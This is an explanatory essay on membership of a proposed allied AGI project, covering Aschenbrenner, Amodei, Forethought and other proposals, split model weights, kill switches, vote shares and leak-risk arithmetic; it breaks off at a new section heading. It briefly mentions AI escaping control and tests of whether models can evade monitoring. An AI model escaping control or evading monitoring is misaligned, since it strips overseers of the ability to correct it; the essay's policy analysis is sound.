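# Which countries should belong to an allied AI coalition?

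## What an allied AI project is and why its membership is disputed

An allied AI project is a proposed programme in which the United States and a limited group of other governments would jointly sponsor and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI). No government has announced one. As of December 2026, private companies build the most capable AI systems, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and restrict trade in the chips they need. An allied project is one option for governments if they become unwilling to leave the work to companies. The proposals made so far differ on which governments should belong.

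### Terms

People use "AGI" loosely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with an unusually concrete plan for such a project, defines the term strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run them on compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model without paying for the chips, electricity or research. If several states hold copies, the weights are only as secure as the least careful state keeps them.

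States can take part as members, which have a formal share in the project's decisions, or as partners, which have a contract, an investment or a licence but no vote. A country could sell the project electricity for thirty years without becoming a member.

### Four ways to organise the work

Forethought compares the allied project with three alternatives: a project that the US government runs alone, private enterprise under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations.

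The US-only option has official backers. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of what a single project under direct federal control would need, cites that call and notes that the Defense Production Act might allow the president to compel companies to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, calls for several national "moonshots" at once, including a computing cluster on a military base under a general officer.

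Forethought argues that bringing in allies would limit what any one country could do with the technology and so lower the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. It would also make a formal agreement to share the benefits more likely. Members who pool their resources might build a longer lead over competitors, which would give them time to pause at dangerous moments and less reason to rush into military uses. But Forethought also warns that bureaucracy could let a rival overtake the project or lead to mistakes bad enough for the AI to escape control. Secrets could also leak from more places if more governments are involved.

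Regulated private enterprise is closest to what exists now. An allied project would be more likely than private firms to become the only developer of AGI. Forethought considers this an advantage because a sole developer would have no competitors to race and could spend more time on safety. Governments might also protect the weights better than companies do. But the monopoly is also the main drawback, because a single project would concentrate power that somebody could abuse and would probably innovate less than competing firms.

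A UN-led project would be more legitimate, apparently meaning that it would have a better right to decide on the world's behalf, and China would be more likely to join it. Forethought still prefers an allied project because governments might actually agree to it. An allied project would require fewer concessions to authoritarian states, and a deadlocked Security Council could not stall it. But if China stays outside, it may race against the project or come into conflict with its members.

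The allied project can be seen as lying between the US-only project and the UN project. Each new member moves it slightly closer to the UN project, adding checks on Washington and broadening its claim to speak for others, but also adding secrets to guard and governments to consult. Forethought holds its preference tentatively and describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The comparison rests on judgement, since private development is the only one of the four options that anyone has tried with frontier AI.

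### Where the allied idea comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of the idea in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could keep its model weights from Chinese spies and no chief executive should command what Aschenbrenner expected to become the most powerful military weapon. He imagined something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of AI labs, cloud companies and the government, rather than civil servants writing the code.

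Aschenbrenner proposed two circles of countries around this American core. He modeled the inner one on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their resources to develop nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. His candidates were Britain, because Google's DeepMind is there; Japan and South Korea, for their place in the chip supply chain; and NATO and other core democracies, for their industry. The outer circle could include non-democracies, which would give up building their own superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) in return for its peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use it offensively against them.

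Dubach checked this forecast in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure were on course, but little of the political half had come true. The labs had not merged, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the US government had loosened its export controls, the rules that require a licence to send a technology abroad. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later.

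Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies because he was worried about autocracy. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) called this an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, scale up fast and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the technology's benefits to a widening group of countries that supported its strategy. Amodei listed no members, but the test was whether a country was a democracy. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) kept that test, referring to "the US and its democratic allies", but added that democratic governments could turn the same tools on their own citizens and would need hard limits.

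*Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei's fullest version of the proposal, describes a looser and wider coalition than Aschenbrenner's alliance. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the paper proposes no common laboratory. The coalition would begin with ideologically aligned democracies and then admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. This is closer to a trade and defence bloc than to a joint AGI project, so a state could reasonably qualify for membership and still be a poor choice to hold part of a model's weights.

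The Special Competitive Studies Project supports national moonshots, but its *Memorandum for President Trump on Allies & Partners* also urges Washington to organise its "most capable and secure partners" to reach AGI before China does. For the most sensitive work, it recommends following the example of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The memorandum names two countries in connection with AGI, both for their energy: Japan, with more than 20 gigawatts of idle nuclear capacity, and Canada, with hydropower and fossil fuels. It lists Finland, Sweden, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India as sources of advanced network technology, which is a much weaker claim to a place in AGI development.

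The think tank would rank countries by their capabilities, resources, security practices and ideological alignment, and let them move up as they improve. Lower-ranked countries would get models with built-in guardrails, or applications that do not expose the model weights, in exchange for help with non-proliferation. This arrangement, "AGI for Peace", is named after Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology.

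Forethought's list of founders is the Five Eyes plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which it regards as essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is not on that list or among the candidates that Aschenbrenner and the think tank name.

### Who holds the inputs

That absence is odd given how AI chips are made. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones. To print the finest circuits, manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes, with optics from Germany. Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and materials. Fabrication and packaging take place largely in Taiwan, above all at TSMC. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) treats this reliance on foreign manufacturing as a weakness of any US national project, because China might plant hidden devices in the components and because moving the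 work to America would take years. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy; the American firm Micron makes some too. Energy is more widely available. The Gulf monarchies have plenty of it, and their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) could help pay for data centres. The United States has the deepest private capital. Researchers come from many countries, including India and Israel.

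China's shortage of compute shows how much these specialised suppliers matter. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes much of the shortage to the country's lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography and its inability to make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, but both gaps are real.

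*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. By these figures, no ally has much existing data-centre capacity to offer. Allies matter more as sources of researchers and of inputs for new data centres. The paper also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes, for example, a French-born researcher at a Californian lab. It is better evidence of how much American AI depends on foreigners than of how many of them would leave.

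### What the dispute is about

A new member may bring money, researchers, chips or a wider claim to legitimacy. It may also leak the project's secrets, use the technology against its own people or its neighbours, or delay urgent decisions. Nobody in this debate denies these benefits or risks, but people disagree about how much each contribution is worth and whether the project could buy it instead of admitting the country.

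The suppliers' case for membership rests partly on what they could withhold. The Netherlands could refuse to ship lithography machines, and chipmaking countries could refuse to ship chips or threaten to sell to China instead. Forethought lists these threats along with others, such as closing markets to American AI or forbidding citizens to work on it. It concedes that many look unlikely today. They would become more plausible if governments came to believe that AGI was close and that anyone without it would be powerless.

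Mid-sized countries could also build AI without the United States. Abecassis and colleagues propose that they pool their compute, data and researchers in a partnership of their own. They argue that a country that relies on American or Chinese systems risks data theft and sudden loss of service, while one that avoids those systems falls behind. Foreign governments did lose access in 2026, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, when the US government barred all of them from Anthropic's advanced models. They included close allies that were already using one of the models to find vulnerabilities in critical systems.

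For the United States, the main reason to accept members, apart from their inputs, is political. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member will insist on checks for fear that another will disempower it. It also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want this than one picked at random. Both arguments assume that the members are democracies and that their votes affect decisions. An autocracy could contribute a lot of money, but admitting it would weaken this part of the case for the project.

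Amodei also points out that a non-democratic government with large data centres on its soil could seize them and use the AI running there for its own ends. He ranks this danger well below the one from China, and also below the danger that leading democracies will abuse AI themselves. Refusing the host country a vote does not remove the danger, because it comes from where the data centres are.

To partly address delay, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving the other countries influence over a small number of decisions and letting the US government decide the rest. That keeps the project quick but makes membership less valuable. A short list of founders also speeds agreement, but Forethought admits that its own list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

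Some critics reject the strategy of an allied AI project altogether. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls it "fundamentally flawed" regardless of one's ethics or geopolitics, and says it goes against America's security interests. If he is right, choosing different members would not fix its flaws.

Proposals for an alliance choose members by what a country supplies, by how far its partners can trust its government, or, often, by both. Britain, Japan and South Korea do well enough on both criteria that all three proposals that name countries mention them, although South Korea's business in China complicates its case. The Gulf monarchies have energy and money but are autocracies. Taiwan is a democracy that makes AI chips, but Forethought leaves it off the list of founding members because its absence might make China more willing to join.

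## Deciding what membership gives and requires

Whether a country should belong to an allied AI project depends on what membership would give it. Granting a seat on the governing board is fairly safe. Allowing a country to host a data centre that runs the project's best model is much riskier, because the host government could seize it. The same country could qualify for the seat but not the data centre, so nobody can decide which countries should belong until the rights of membership are defined.

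A project could grant a member country at least seven rights separately: votes, a share of the profits, access to the models, permission to buy advanced chips, data centres on its soil, part of the encrypted model weights, and access to a kill switch for the data centres. In return, the project could require the country to contribute money and supplies such as chips or electricity, promise not to train frontier models outside the project, and follow the project's security rules. Aschenbrenner and the Special Competitive Studies Project both name countries, but neither divides up these rights in much detail.

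### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's research note does divide them. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, also posted it to a forum, with footnotes, as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, and in one footnote he says he increasingly doubts the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get AI systems to do what people intend. But the plan is specific enough that readers can check its arithmetic.

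The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began negotiating permanent agreements in 1969, and these took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat was privatised in 2001, after fibre-optic cables had begun to compete with its satellites and the Cold War had ended. MacAskill's draft treaty is also temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

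The nine founders are the Five Eyes and the four chip-supply countries: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Any other government may join by buying shares and accepting the rules, and the draft explicitly invites China and the European Union. Companies may buy shares but get no votes.

Countries that stay outside can still be "in good standing" if they don't train very large models without the project's permission and don't attack its members, by computer or otherwise. They would receive some of the profits, the right to buy access to certain models and to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Neither condition concerns how a government treats its own citizens, so a dictatorship could qualify.

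| Right | Founders | Other states that buy shares | Non-members in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Yes, plus a separate count of founders on major decisions | Yes, in proportion to shares | Unclear |
| Profits | In proportion to investment | In proportion to investment | Part of a reserved 10% |
| Model access | Yes | Yes | Yes, restricted |
| Buying frontier chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hosting data centres | Yes | No | No |
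| Part of the encrypted weights | Yes | No | No |
| Kill switch | Yes | No | No |

The right to buy chips is valuable because it covers more than the newest hardware. The draft reserves this right for members and gives Nvidia's H100 as an example of a frontier chip. The H100 dates from 2022, and companies in many countries use it. A country that declined to join could keep every promise and still be unable to buy more of the hardware it already has.

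Most governments would miss model access sooner than any other membership right, as those that the United States cut off in June 2026 discovered. MacAskill's draft treats deploying a model as a major decision, which the United States could not make alone. But the draft does not make clear whether cutting off one member counts as a deployment decision. If it does not, the United States could cut a member off by simple majority.

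### Splitting the weights and stopping the machines

Under MacAskill's proposal, founders get three rights that other members do not, and two of these are meant to restrain the United States. He worries that once the project has built AGI, the US government might take over the data centres and keep the AGI for itself. He therefore wants to encrypt the weights and distribute them in parts, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree.

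He suggests Shamir's secret sharing. The project could encrypt the weights with a key, which is a large number, and pick a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key. It would then give each of the nine founders one other point on the curve. Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders could recover the key together. Five founders would learn nothing about it, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their five points and has that key as its value at zero.

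Splitting the key makes it less risky to add a founder, because a thief has to steal from six founders instead of only the least careful one. But this protects only the stored model. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Letting a country host the model is therefore much riskier than giving it part of the key, and the split key is weak protection against an American takeover once the model is running.

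The kill switch is meant to cover that case. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to it, though MacAskill does not specify whether one of them could use it alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the entire project. MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept this, and offers a milder version suggested by Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's processors and could destroy only its own, so a small founder could damage the project but not stop it.

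### Counting the votes

Votes are proportional to equity. The United States gets 52 per cent, the other eight founders share 15 per cent, countries in good standing get 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages. The United States can therefore win any ordinary vote by itself. MacAskill intends this, partly because he assumes the United States would not accept less.

The other eight founders would average just under 1.9 per cent each. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so New Zealand would not get one if the eight divided their share in proportion to the size of their economies. Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing is divided equally among them, and the other half is divided by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity free, roughly half the stake that an average small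 founder has to buy.

Under the draft treaty, major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the values the AI is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging whether a country is in good standing, and amending the treaty. No group can reach two thirds without the United States, since all the other shares add up to 48 per cent. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points. One rich state could buy that many of the 23 on offer, and the two governments could then make major decisions even if all the other founders objected.

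As a safeguard against this, the main text of MacAskill's note also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Any four founders could therefore block one. The four chip countries could do so by voting together, and so could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes, so the United States and one large investor could rewrite the treaty by themselves.

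Even the American share of the vote is uncertain, because some of the equity may carry no votes. Shares that companies buy certainly carry none. Countries in good standing may have none either, since the draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, although the main text ties votes to equity and gives them to "only countries", without mentioning membership. The draft does not settle whether shares without votes drop out of the count. If they do, the American position improves quickly:

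| Shares that drop out of the count | Points left | US share of the vote | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |
| The 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| The 23 points for sale, while unsold or if companies buy them all | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| All 33 points outside the founders | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

On the project's first day, before it had sold any shares, the United States might already have two thirds of the votes, enough to decide everything alone. But if the 33 points outside the founders carry no votes and still count towards the total, the founders would hold the only 67 votes, and a major decision would need 66.7 of them. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block it, so nearly every founder would have a veto. There is no rule to settle which of these would happen.

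So the rule that counts founders matters more to a small country than the shares do. Under this rule, adding one or two founders also makes deadlock more likely. A major decision would need seven votes with ten founders and eight with eleven, but four objectors could block it in either case. MacAskill advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, because they could bargain for more together. The founder rule seems an obvious demand for them to make.

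The draft also changes the default to admission, so a government that offers the money and accepts the rules gets in unless the members take a major decision to exclude it. The United States could always prevent an exclusion. Default admission fits poorly with MacAskill's preference for a coalition of democracies, because it would let in an autocracy with enough money. The autocracy would not get a data centre, a part of the key or the kill switch, but it would get votes, and those might complete a two-thirds majority.

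### What members owe

Founders invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project paid for one run of that size, the United States would owe $520 billion and the eight smaller founders $150 billion in total. Members may also contribute goods or services, which suits countries whose main asset is an industry. The supply commitments MacAskill has in mind include a guaranteed number of chips for the United States, priority when chips are scarce, and perhaps a rule that manufacturers sell the most advanced chips only to the project.

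The note recommends extensive security protection but specifies few rules. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggested some. The project could require strong security from the companies it hires. Member governments could forbid frontier development in their countries unless it met the same standard, and give government-level protection to the developers doing that work. The commenter also proposed that an AGI project share only some of its technical information with members, whereas the original Intelsat shared all of it. These duties would be a small burden for a country with no frontier developer and a larger one for Britain, where Google DeepMind is based.

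The duty not to compete would restrict members most. MacAskill words it in different ways. In his summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. Later, they stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", meaning models that could automate AI research. Under the draft treaty, a member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations only if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to do much AI research on its own. Members may train any model below that limit.

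### Why the training limit is too high

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Under the draft treaty, a company in any member country could have trained them without anyone's permission, because they used less than a tenth of the compute at which permission is required.

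The figure does not cover every Claude model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would also be under the limit. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big model, whose training the company has postponed to January 2027, to exceed the limit, at about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

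Other companies may need more computing power for the same result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he does not have their figures, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A competitor that used five times as much computing power as Anthropic would still be under 10²⁷ FLOPs in most cases.

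The project could lower the limit, and MacAskill expects it to adjust the number as algorithms improve. That change is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently make it alone and bind everybody else. McCandlish says that since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for regulating large developers, a hundredth of the draft's 10²⁷. If chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10²⁷ operations take about 320,000 H100s three months, while 10²⁵ operations take about 3,200 H100s the same time. Far more companies have 3,200 chips than 320,000, and a government that wanted to cheat could hide the smaller number much more easily. A limit low enough to catch today's best models would therefore make members give up more of their own AI industry and would be harder for inspectors to enforce.

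Kaplan doubts that any single measure of training is good enough. He was responding to an OpenAI proposal to set limits by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. In Faisal's data, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan would instead test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. If an allied project adopted such tests, each member would have to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies, which is a much greater demand on a government than promising to stay below a training limit.

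## Testing whether one more member is worth the risk

Once the project has settled what members receive and owe, it can judge a candidate by what would change if that country joined. Much of what a country can offer would reach the project even if the country stayed out. For example, ASML sells lithography machines to foreign chipmakers even though the Netherlands has no vote in any AGI project. Only what membership would add beyond ordinary sales should count in a candidate's favour.

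The entry test has five steps:

1. Name the contribution precisely, for example "two gigawatts of electricity from 2028" rather than "energy".
2. Ask who else could supply it, and how long the switch would take.
3. Ask whether a contract, licence or investment would secure it without a vote.
4. Estimate how much membership would add to the risk of leaks and, separately, to the risk that the country misuses the technology or its vote.
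5. Compare the extra benefit with the extra risk.

The third step will probably eliminate the most candidates, because the project can get electricity, chips and capital by contract. Contracts work less well if the supplier's government would gain more from breaking them than it would lose in penalties. They don't work at all for political contributions, because allies admitted to stop Washington from abusing AGI need votes to do it.

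### Why an essential supplier can ask for more

The Shapley value is a standard measure in game theory of how much each participant contributes to a joint project. It is the average amount a participant adds by joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join.

Suppose the project is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The United States has everything except electricity, which either country A or country B could supply in full. The three can join in six orders:

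| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the project possible |
|---|---|
| US, A, B | A |
| US, B, A | B |
| A, US, B | US |
| B, US, A | US |
| A, B, US | US |
| B, A, US | US |

The United States gets 4/6 of the value, and A and B get 1/6 each. If B's power stations are unavailable, B adds nothing, whatever order the countries join in. The project then becomes possible once both the United States and A have joined, so they get half each. A's share triples, although it is selling the same electricity.

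Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, notes that economists usually treat the Shapley value as a fair division rather than a prediction. For predictions they often use the core, the set of divisions that no group of participants could improve on by leaving and working together. In the example with two suppliers, the core gives the United States everything. If A asked for even a small share, the United States and B could drop A and divide that share between them. If A is the only supplier, every division between A and the United States is in the core, so the outcome depends on how well they bargain. The two methods give a replaceable supplier different shares, but both give an essential one a much stronger position.

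A small contributor can be worth as much to a coalition as a large one. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament of 100 seats has two parties with 46 seats each, one with 5 and three with a single seat. The five-seat party and the two large parties each have a Shapley value of one third, because any two of them can form a majority. The single-seat parties have a value of zero because their votes never change the result. A small country that makes one indispensable component could be in the position of the five-seat party.

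These calculations leave out some of what a supplier can do. A and B could negotiate as a bloc, which would raise their combined share from a third to a half. The basic theory also assumes that outsiders cannot reduce what a coalition achieves, but a chipmaking country left out of the project could sell to China. However, A's strong position lasts only until B repairs its power stations, while a vote might last until the treaty expires. A generous contract is therefore usually better than a seat when the shortage is temporary. Whatever a supplier's bargaining power allows it to demand, the project may still prefer to pay in money.

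### How one careless member affects the others

Keeping a secret is a public good for the members, since all of them benefit whether or not they helped. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good sometimes equals the smallest contribution rather than the sum of all contributions, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Secrecy is close to this case, because guarding eight laboratories well does not protect a file that a spy can copy from a ninth.

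Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems. In his model, adding participants doesn't change reliability if they all face the same costs and benefits. If their costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose costs are very high. The others then have no reason to try harder than that participant, so they may reduce their own effort.

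Suppose, for illustration, that nine members each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of a serious leak. The probability of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6 per cent. Adding a tenth member with a 10 per cent chance raises it to 1 − (0.98⁹ × 0.9), or 25.0 per cent. Admitting that country is worthwhile only if the yearly benefit exceeds 8.3 per cent of the loss from a leak.

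If a leak cost the members $1 trillion, the price that MacAskill expects for the largest training run, the tenth member would have to contribute $83 billion a year more as a member than it would under a contract. A tenth member as careful as the other nine would add only 1.7 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak, so it would have to contribute about $17 billion more. This test is harsher than Varian's model, in which an equally careful newcomer does no harm, because here every member gives thieves one more place to try.

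The gap between $83 billion and $17 billion is a reason to make candidates improve their security before they join. Varian finds that, in weakest-link systems, simply making participants pay for failures does not generally produce the right amount of effort. A negligence rule can produce it by setting a standard of care and charging only those who fall below it. For an AI project, that would mean a security standard, inspections to check that members meet it, and penalties for members that failed an inspection or leaked after neglecting the rules.

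### How far to trust the arithmetic

Leaks are unlikely to be independent. Members might all use the same software, so one flaw could expose all of them. In the extreme case, any attack that succeeds against one of the careful members also succeeds against everybody else. The nine then face a combined risk of 2 per cent, and the careless tenth member raises it to 10 per cent. The total is much lower than if leaks were independent, but the newcomer still adds 8 points. Members may also influence one another's behaviour. Suppose that leaks are independent, but the newcomer's arrival makes the other nine relax, so that each of their risks rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The total would then reach 31.6 per cent, and admission would have added 15 points instead of 8.3.

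The assumption of equal risks is also doubtful, because the United States may be the largest source of leaks. It has most of the frontier developers and would hold half of the computing power under MacAskill's plan. If its yearly risk were 30 per cent and the other eight members stayed at 2, the project's yearly risk would be 40.4 per cent before a tenth member joined. The careless tenth member would add 6.0 percentage points instead of 8.3, since in many years the secret would already have leaked without it. Better American security would lower the total risk, but a careless ally would then add more to it.

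tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, give some reason to look at the United States first. They divide Chinese AI capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, researchers and data, and those that China gets from America. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively fixable. It requires only access to a model's answers, which an ordinary customer has, so keeping an ally off the board would do nothing to stop it. They do not estimate how much each route contributes, however, and their list cannot show which allies would be safe.

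The project can also limit what a new member can leak. If the tenth country got a vote but no data centre and little technical information, its yearly risk might fall from 10 per cent to 1, and it would add only 0.8 points to the project's total risk. Giving a member one part of a split key is safer still. If nine founders each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing their part in a given year, the chance of thieves getting the six parts they need would be about one in 200 million. Assuming independence is very generous, but the risk of admitting a country still depends heavily on which rights it gets.

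The loss from a leak depends partly on how soon rivals would have caught up without it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the American frontier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, late November 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. If the gap is between four and nine months, stealing today's best model would save a Chinese lab roughly that much time. Because that loss is far from permanent, a new member needs to bring less benefit to justify the risk.

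But the current gap is a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do near AGI. An allied project is supposed to lengthen the lead, and if it succeeds, each stolen model would be worth more. A lead of a few months might also matter far more once AI can do most AI research. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down to work on safety. The same applies to an allied project that intended to pause, because a rival with stolen weights could use the pause to overtake it.

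### Misuse by the members themselves

The leak calculation covers only theft by outsiders. A member could also do harm with access the project gave it, and this value risk takes different forms.

A government could use the AI at home to watch its citizens, censor them or find its opponents. It needs only access to a capable model, so keeping it out of the coalition does not prevent this if the project sells it the same model. Membership could reduce the risk if it came with enforceable conditions, such as Amodei's requirement that coalition members renounce AI-powered repression.

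A government could also use the AI to attack or coerce its neighbours. The danger depends on its military strength, its disputes and its form of government, and a democracy at war may be a greater risk than a peaceful autocracy. Other members could end up helping to arm one side of a conflict they had no part in. Restrictions on military use would help only if the project could detect violations and was willing to cut off a member that committed them.

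The last danger is that a new member could vote on what the AI is trained to do. Customers have no such vote, so this is the part of value risk that keeping a country out of the coalition removes most reliably. It could also affect the most people, because the members' votes would shape the model for everyone who uses it. One small member could not normally decide a vote, but when the others were divided it could trade its support for concessions, as a small party can in a divided parliament.

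The project has good reason not to convert value risk into dollars and add it to the expected cost of leaks. If it did, an autocracy with a large enough sovereign wealth fund could always pay its way in. A minimum standard would prevent this. For example, the project could refuse a vote on the AI's training to any government that jails its opponents, whatever that government offered. The project would have to apply the standard repeatedly, because governments, including the American one, change during a long treaty.

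### Two published ways to choose countries

The following two methods turn general ideas about suitable countries into a list, though neither was designed for an AGI project. *From the G7 to a D-10* (Jain, Kroenig and colleagues, 2021), written for the US think tank Atlantic Council, proposes a standing group of leading democracies to coordinate policy on China, Russia, technology, trade and other matters.

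One proposal sets two criteria for membership. Members must be strategically like-minded, meaning they are committed to democracy at home, have an interest in a democratic international order and broadly agree on what threatens it. They must also be able and willing to exert influence around the world. The members that qualify are the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan), Australia, South Korea and the European Union.

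Jain and colleagues would have India, Brazil and South Africa wait to join, citing India's security ties with Russia and recent democratic backsliding, Brazil's ambivalence towards the West, and South Africa's links to Moscow and Beijing. The ten proposed members had about 57 per cent of world GDP in 2019, and these three would have added less than 6 percentage points. The proposal caps membership at twelve or thirteen because agreement is harder in a larger group. Jain and colleagues respond to the charge of exclusivity by arguing that a body can earn legitimacy through results.

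The like-mindedness criterion is a reasonable first check for value risk, although agreement about China is weak evidence of how a government would use AI on its own citizens. The influence criterion is much less useful for an AGI project. Italy qualifies as a large economy, while the Netherlands is represented only through the EU, even though it is home to ASML. Neither criterion tests whether a country can keep secrets, which matters less for a group that mainly holds meetings than for an AGI project.

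*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) scores 19 countries and territories from 0 to 10 in six areas and averages the results. The areas are economic weight, defence, resources and computing infrastructure, diplomatic reach, democracy and AI governance, and participation in international AI governance. The averages run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The score was meant to show that the sample covers a wide range of countries, so using it to choose coalition members would go beyond its purpose.

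| Candidate | In the proposed D-10? | Average score | Resources and computing | Democracy and AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | 7.36 | 6.05 | 7.78 |
| India | Perhaps later | 6.67 | 5.17 | 4.64 |
| Israel | No | 5.88 | 4.09 | 5.22 |
| Taiwan | No | 5.07 | 6.49 | 5.74 |
| United Arab Emirates | No | 4.74 | 3.91 | 5.08 |

Taiwan's average score can obscure the importance of its chips. Taiwan scores highest of all 19 for resources and computing, but only by a hundredth of a point over Japan, because that score also covers minerals, cloud providers and notable AI models. Schwab and colleagues leave out two of Taiwan's six scores because the sources publish no separate figures for it. They give it zero for international participation because they judge that its limited role reflects a real political constraint. Without that zero, its average would be 6.76, slightly above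 India's. Its chips are no easier to replace because of its diplomatic isolation, though that isolation may well make Taiwan harder to admit.

The democracy score is no better as a test of value risk. The United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, scores higher than India (5.08 to 4.64) because the score combines measures of democracy with others such as AI legislation, corruption and government readiness for AI. The defence score rises with military spending and power, which might help an alliance but could also make aggression more dangerous. Neither the overall score nor the D-10 proposal measures how well a country protects secrets, so a project that used either list would have to investigate that itself.

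## How defence and intelligence coalitions admit and remove members

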